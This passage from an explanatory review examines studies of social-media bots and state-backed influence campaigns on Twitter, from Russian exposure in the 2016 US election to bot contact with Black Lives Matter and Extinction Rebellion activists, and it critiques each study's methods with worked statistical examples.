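About 15 people, or 1% of the respondents, accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% of the respondents accounted for 98%. The study counted 786,634 posts from foreign campaigns in the respondents' feeds, of which 86% were Russian, so the other 90% of respondents had an average of about ten Russian posts each in eight months.

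In the last month of the campaign, people's feeds contained an average of only about four Russian posts a day, and the most heavily exposed people pulled that average up. The same feeds averaged 106 posts a day from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

Most of the Russian posts reached respondents through reposts by people they followed. By election day, reposts made up 75% to 80% of the exposure, so the campaign depended heavily on ordinary users to reach people. The exposure figures are upper limits, because the researchers could see what was available in a feed but not what its owner read.

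### Measuring influence against the best possible positions

Newer work tries to estimate how much coordinated accounts add to the spread of a post. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) compares their positions in a chain of reposts with the best positions they could have had. It counts how many other users reposted directly from a coordinated account, then calculates the highest number that the same number of accounts could have achieved anywhere in the chain:

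$$\rho = \frac{I_{\text{observed}}}{I_{\text{best possible}}}$$

If 12 people reposted from five coordinated accounts, and five perfectly placed accounts would have had 120 such reposts, $\rho$ is 0.1.

The researchers calculated this for 4,116 chains from the 2019 British general election. They had to estimate who had reposted from whom, using follower lists and the order of the reposts. $\rho$ was sometimes high in small chains with few coordinated accounts, but it was usually about 0.1 in larger chains.

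The figure may be low partly because the best possible position is often that of the original author, which few accounts of any kind can have. The measure would be more informative if it included ordinary users' scores. Some of the coordinated accounts may have belonged to sincere supporters of a party.

The study's second method gave different results. The researchers simulated a message spreading through repost networks from state-backed campaigns that Twitter had exposed, starting from the campaign's own accounts. Each account that received the message had a 30% chance of passing it along each of its links. For comparison, the researchers also started the message from the same number of accounts in the network's densely connected core. The campaign's accounts spread the message at least as well as the core accounts in most of the Iranian campaigns and in Ecuador's, but generally did worse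 in those of Russia, China and Thailand.

The simulation shows which accounts were well placed to spread a message, not how far any real message went. It also counts the starting accounts as reached. In the network for the United Arab Emirates, 37% of the accounts belonged to the campaign, so the simulation counted that share as reached before anyone had reposted anything.

Counting the starting accounts as part of the reach can make a weak campaign look nearly as good as a strong one. Suppose 2,000 campaign accounts reach 500 others, while 2,000 central accounts reach 1,000. The campaign has reached half as many new accounts, but its total of 2,500 is 83% of the central accounts' total of 3,000.

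### Infiltration, appeal and flooding

Researchers can't ethically release thousands of deceptive bots to see which tactic works best, but they can simulate the bots. Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024) did this in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*. Their co-author Menczer also worked on several of the Twitter studies described earlier.

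Their model places simulated accounts in a follower network based on real Twitter data. Each account has a short feed of posts from the accounts it follows. At every step, an account either writes something new or reposts something from its feed, and more appealing posts have a better chance. Every post also has a quality score, which for bots' posts is always zero. The researchers then varied three things:

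- Infiltration is the probability that an ordinary account follows any given bot.
- Deceptive appeal is the chance that a bot's post is highly attractive despite its lack of quality.
- Flooding is the number of posts the bots publish.

Infiltration did the most damage. It could cut the average quality of posts in the system by more than half, and by about 70% when the bots also flooded the network with appealing posts. Even a low probability of following each bot adds up if there are many bots. If an ordinary account has a 1% chance of following each of 100 bots, the chance that it follows at least one is

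$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

In the model, bots that concentrated on influential or vulnerable users did less damage to overall quality than bots that gained followers at random. This result is an average across all users, so it doesn't necessarily mean that mentioning celebrities is a poor tactic for an operator who wants to reach one community or one person, such as a president.

The result holds only if bots get human followers, which real operators find difficult. The model sets the level of infiltration in advance and does not explain how a new account would achieve it. It also treats everything bots post as worthless, although the Catalan bots mostly shared news headlines. Finally, we cannot infer what users believe from the poor posts that fill their feeds.

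*Simulating Strategies for Defense Against Brand-Targeted Online Disinformation* (Boots, 2026) treats seeing, believing and sharing a false claim as separate steps. In its simulation, a claim about a company spread fastest in networks with a few very well-connected accounts. Truong and colleagues also found such networks to be vulnerable. Tight communities partly contained the claim until extra visibility carried it from one to another. The simulation does not test bots directly, because that visibility came from the platform's ranking.

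### Opinions and votes in 2016

The best-known studies of opinion examine contact with Internet Research Agency accounts. These accounts are an imperfect test of bots because people largely ran them, though the agency also used automated posting tools. The title of *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (2022) also suggests human operators, since software does not need holidays.

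Eady and colleagues surveyed their respondents in April 2016 and again just before the November election. Comparing each person's two sets of answers removed the influence of anything about the person that stayed the same. The questions covered general ideology and eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border. The researchers also asked where respondents thought Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton stood, to measure whether the candidates seemed to be moving further apart.

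People with more exposure to the Russian posts did not change their views in any consistent direction. For 17 of the 18 measures, the researchers ruled out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. If answers on a scale from 0 to 100 had a standard deviation of 30 points, this limit would be 6 points. Smaller effects remain possible. A large experiment with political advertisements, which the study cites for comparison, found an effect of about 0.01 standard deviations.

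Exposure was also unrelated to how people voted. The central estimate was a reduction of 0.18 percentage points in the vote for Trump, with a 90% interval from a 1.15-point reduction to a 0.78-point increase.

Even the top of that range would probably not have decided the election. Each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so an increase of 0.78 points would move the margin among Twitter users by about 1.6 points. Only 21% of American adults used Twitter, so if they voted at the same rate as everyone else, the margin among all voters would move by about 0.3 points. Clinton needed to win Wisconsin, among other states, and Trump won it by 0.77 points.

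Strong Republicans were the most exposed, with about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. Most already favoured Trump, so the posts could win him few new votes. The campaign might have affected undecided voters differently, but this study had little data on those who were heavily exposed.

The study did not assign exposure at random, and it covers only Twitter. It does not measure the effect of the hacked emails that Russia released, or of posts on Facebook. Eady and colleagues also suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, which could weaken their trust in elections even if the posts persuaded nobody.

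### Forty-four people in late 2017

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, studied people who had interacted with the agency's accounts. They surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week, then surveyed them again a month later. Interaction included liking or reposting an account's posts, following the account, or having a friend who mentioned it.

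The researchers found no significant association between interacting with the Russian accounts and changes in any of six outcomes. Four came from the surveys, including how warmly people felt about the other party and how liberal or conservative they were. The other two were how many political accounts they followed and how one-sided those accounts were.

However, the main comparison included only 44 people who had first interacted with the accounts during that month, against 1,106 who had not. In a simple comparison of two groups, the smallest difference that researchers have an 80% chance of detecting is about

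$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{1}{44}+\frac{1}{1106}} \approx 0.43$$

standard deviations. The method that Bail and colleagues used is more elaborate, but it cannot turn 44 people into a large sample. If a month of contact had moved people's views by a tenth of a standard deviation, the study would probably have missed it.

A second analysis covered February 2016 to April 2018 and included 213 people with some contact. By the same formula, it could detect a difference as small as about 0.21 standard deviations. It detected no difference either, even among people with three or more interactions, but the only available outcome measure was where people placed themselves on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative.

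The Twitter users most likely to interact with the Russian accounts were unusually interested in politics and mainly followed politicians and commentators from their own side. Bail and colleagues suggest that the accounts did not polarise these users because the users were already polarised. Interactions with the accounts also made up only 0.1% of the users' likes, mentions and reposts on average.

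*Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump* (2023) describes a similar limit for bots. Those that promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory had less estimated impact per bot than others, probably because so many of their followers already agreed with them. This impact was calculated with a mathematical measure and is not an observed change in people's opinions.

There is some evidence of changed behaviour. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays* cites a working paper that found people posted at a different rate and in a different tone after the agency's automated accounts contacted them. The working paper treats this as a correlation, because the agency may have contacted people who were already becoming more active.

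An openly artificial test also suggests that a bot can affect opinion. *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* describes the earlier experiment from which the participants in the 2017 surveys came. Researchers had paid some of them to follow a bot that reposted opinion leaders from the other party, so unlike most targets of bots, these people had a financial reason to follow the account.

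### Black Lives Matter after the peak

People may lose touch with one another without changing their opinions. Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026), in *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, studied this among Twitter users who had posted about Black Lives Matter on 7 and 8 June 2020, two weeks after the police killing of George Floyd. They selected 92,078 well-connected users and looked at whom those users reposted on 1 and 2 September.

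The researchers measured cohesion in two ways. For 3,291 individuals, they calculated the clustering among the people around them. For 642 small groups, they calculated the density of links between the human members. Both measures excluded accounts they had classified as bots.

Where people had more contact with bots in June, cohesion had typically fallen further by September. The table shows the strength of this association, and negative numbers mean a greater loss of cohesion. The figures for individuals and groups use different scales. As a rough guide, an estimate more than twice as large as its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance.

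| Comparison | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no adjustment | −0.282 | 0.030 |
| Individuals, adjusted for clustering in May | −0.028 | 0.017 |
| Individuals, also adjusted for account characteristics | −0.040 | 0.018 |
| Individuals, also adjusted for opinion of the movement | −0.028 | 0.018 |
| Groups, no adjustment | −0.871 | 0.154 |
| Groups, adjusted for density in May and account characteristics | −0.705 | 0.184 |

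For individuals, about nine tenths of the association disappears after adjusting for how clustered their contacts were before the protests. The remainder is small and not always distinguishable from zero. The result for groups is much more robust.

But this finding has another possible explanation. The researchers adjusted for each group's density in May, not in June. A group that was unusually busy in June might have had many links of every kind, both among its human members and with bots, and so had more links to lose afterwards. If two groups both returned to a density of 20% in September, the one that was denser in June would have fallen further.

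| | Links with bots in June | Human density in June | Human density in September | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Group B | 10% | 30% | 20% | 10 points |

In this example, bots had no effect on cohesion. Group A had more contact with bots and lost more cohesion, but only because both groups returned to their normal levels.

Li and colleagues report that the loss of cohesion was concentrated among supporters of the movement. For individuals, the difference between supporters and others was statistically significant. But the same model implies that more contact with bots went with a gain in cohesion among people who were neutral or opposed, which is hard to explain if bots simply weaken human ties. The difference between supporters and others was no longer significant when the researchers counted only September reposts about Black Lives Matter, which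 left 714 people, and it was never significant for groups.

The study also classified 55% of the core users as bots. Stricter thresholds reduced this to as little as 42%, still a remarkably high share. The researchers called an account a bot only when two methods agreed, which should have prevented some errors. But if many of the supposed bots were protesters, "contact with bots" would partly mean contact with other protesters, and the human network would be missing many of its real members.

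The movement's human network did not break up either. Its average clustering was 0.029 in June and 0.030 in September, although the September figure includes reposts on every subject and the June figure includes only those about the protests. Li and colleagues write that the erosion "has little to do with what bots say", but they did not compare bots that said different things. Their data justify investigating whether bots weaken movements, most simply by comparing groups that were equally dense in June.

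### Angrier, but no less committed

The same team had earlier studied what happened to climate activists who talked with bots. *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres, 2024) used Twitter posts about the protest group Extinction Rebellion from November and December 2019. The details here are from the preprint, *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, which covers 303 people who had replied to or quoted a bot and 184 similar users who had not.

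The researchers followed both groups for 30 days before and 30 days after the encounter and compared how much each had changed:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{bot contact}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{no contact}}$$

Suppose the tone of posts, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.10 to 0.02 among people who had encountered a bot and from 0.10 to 0.07 among people who had not. The estimated effect would be −0.08 − (−0.03), or −0.05. Subtracting the change in the second group removes the influence of events that affected everybody, such as bad news about the climate.

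After contact with a bot, people's posts became more negative than those of the comparison group. Contact with bots that resembled known political ones also led people to post more, while contact with other kinds led them to post less. But only about 7% of people who had contact with a bot switched between supporting and opposing the protests, compared with 6% of the comparison group.

The calculation works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without contact with a bot. The researchers matched people on measures such as their numbers of posts and followers, but not on their mood. Someone who is getting angrier about the protests may be more likely to answer a provocative post, whoever wrote it. In that case, the anger would have led to the contact with the bot.

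The study also looked at four sudden bursts of posts. In all four, the number of posts by bots helped predict how many people would post about half an hour later, and in three the reverse was also true. The bots may have prompted people to post, or both may have reacted to the same news, with the bots reacting first. As in the Black Lives Matter study, a large share of the accounts, 48%, counted as bots.

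### How an average can miss the targets

A survey of ordinary users can miss serious harm that bots do to a few people. If floods of abuse had driven 500 American journalists off Twitter in 2016, a random sample of 1,496 of the country's 51 million users would have included an average of 0.015 of them. Researchers would have had to repeat the survey about 68 times to expect to find one.

Bots can affect people without changing their political opinions. The journalists' departure could deprive other people of a source of news. Someone can lose money to a fake support account, or search for a protest and find only advertisements. A survey about immigration or border walls would not measure these effects.

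Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. If one kind of bot provokes 100 people into posting once more a day and another kind leads 100 other people to post once less a day, the average change is zero, although 200 people have changed how often they post. The Extinction Rebellion study found opposite changes of this kind.

None of this proves that the harm is common. Even in Hui Bo's case, it is unclear whether the operators caused X's restrictions. To measure such effects, researchers would have to compare people under attack with similar people who were not attacked, and see who posted less, lost contacts or left.
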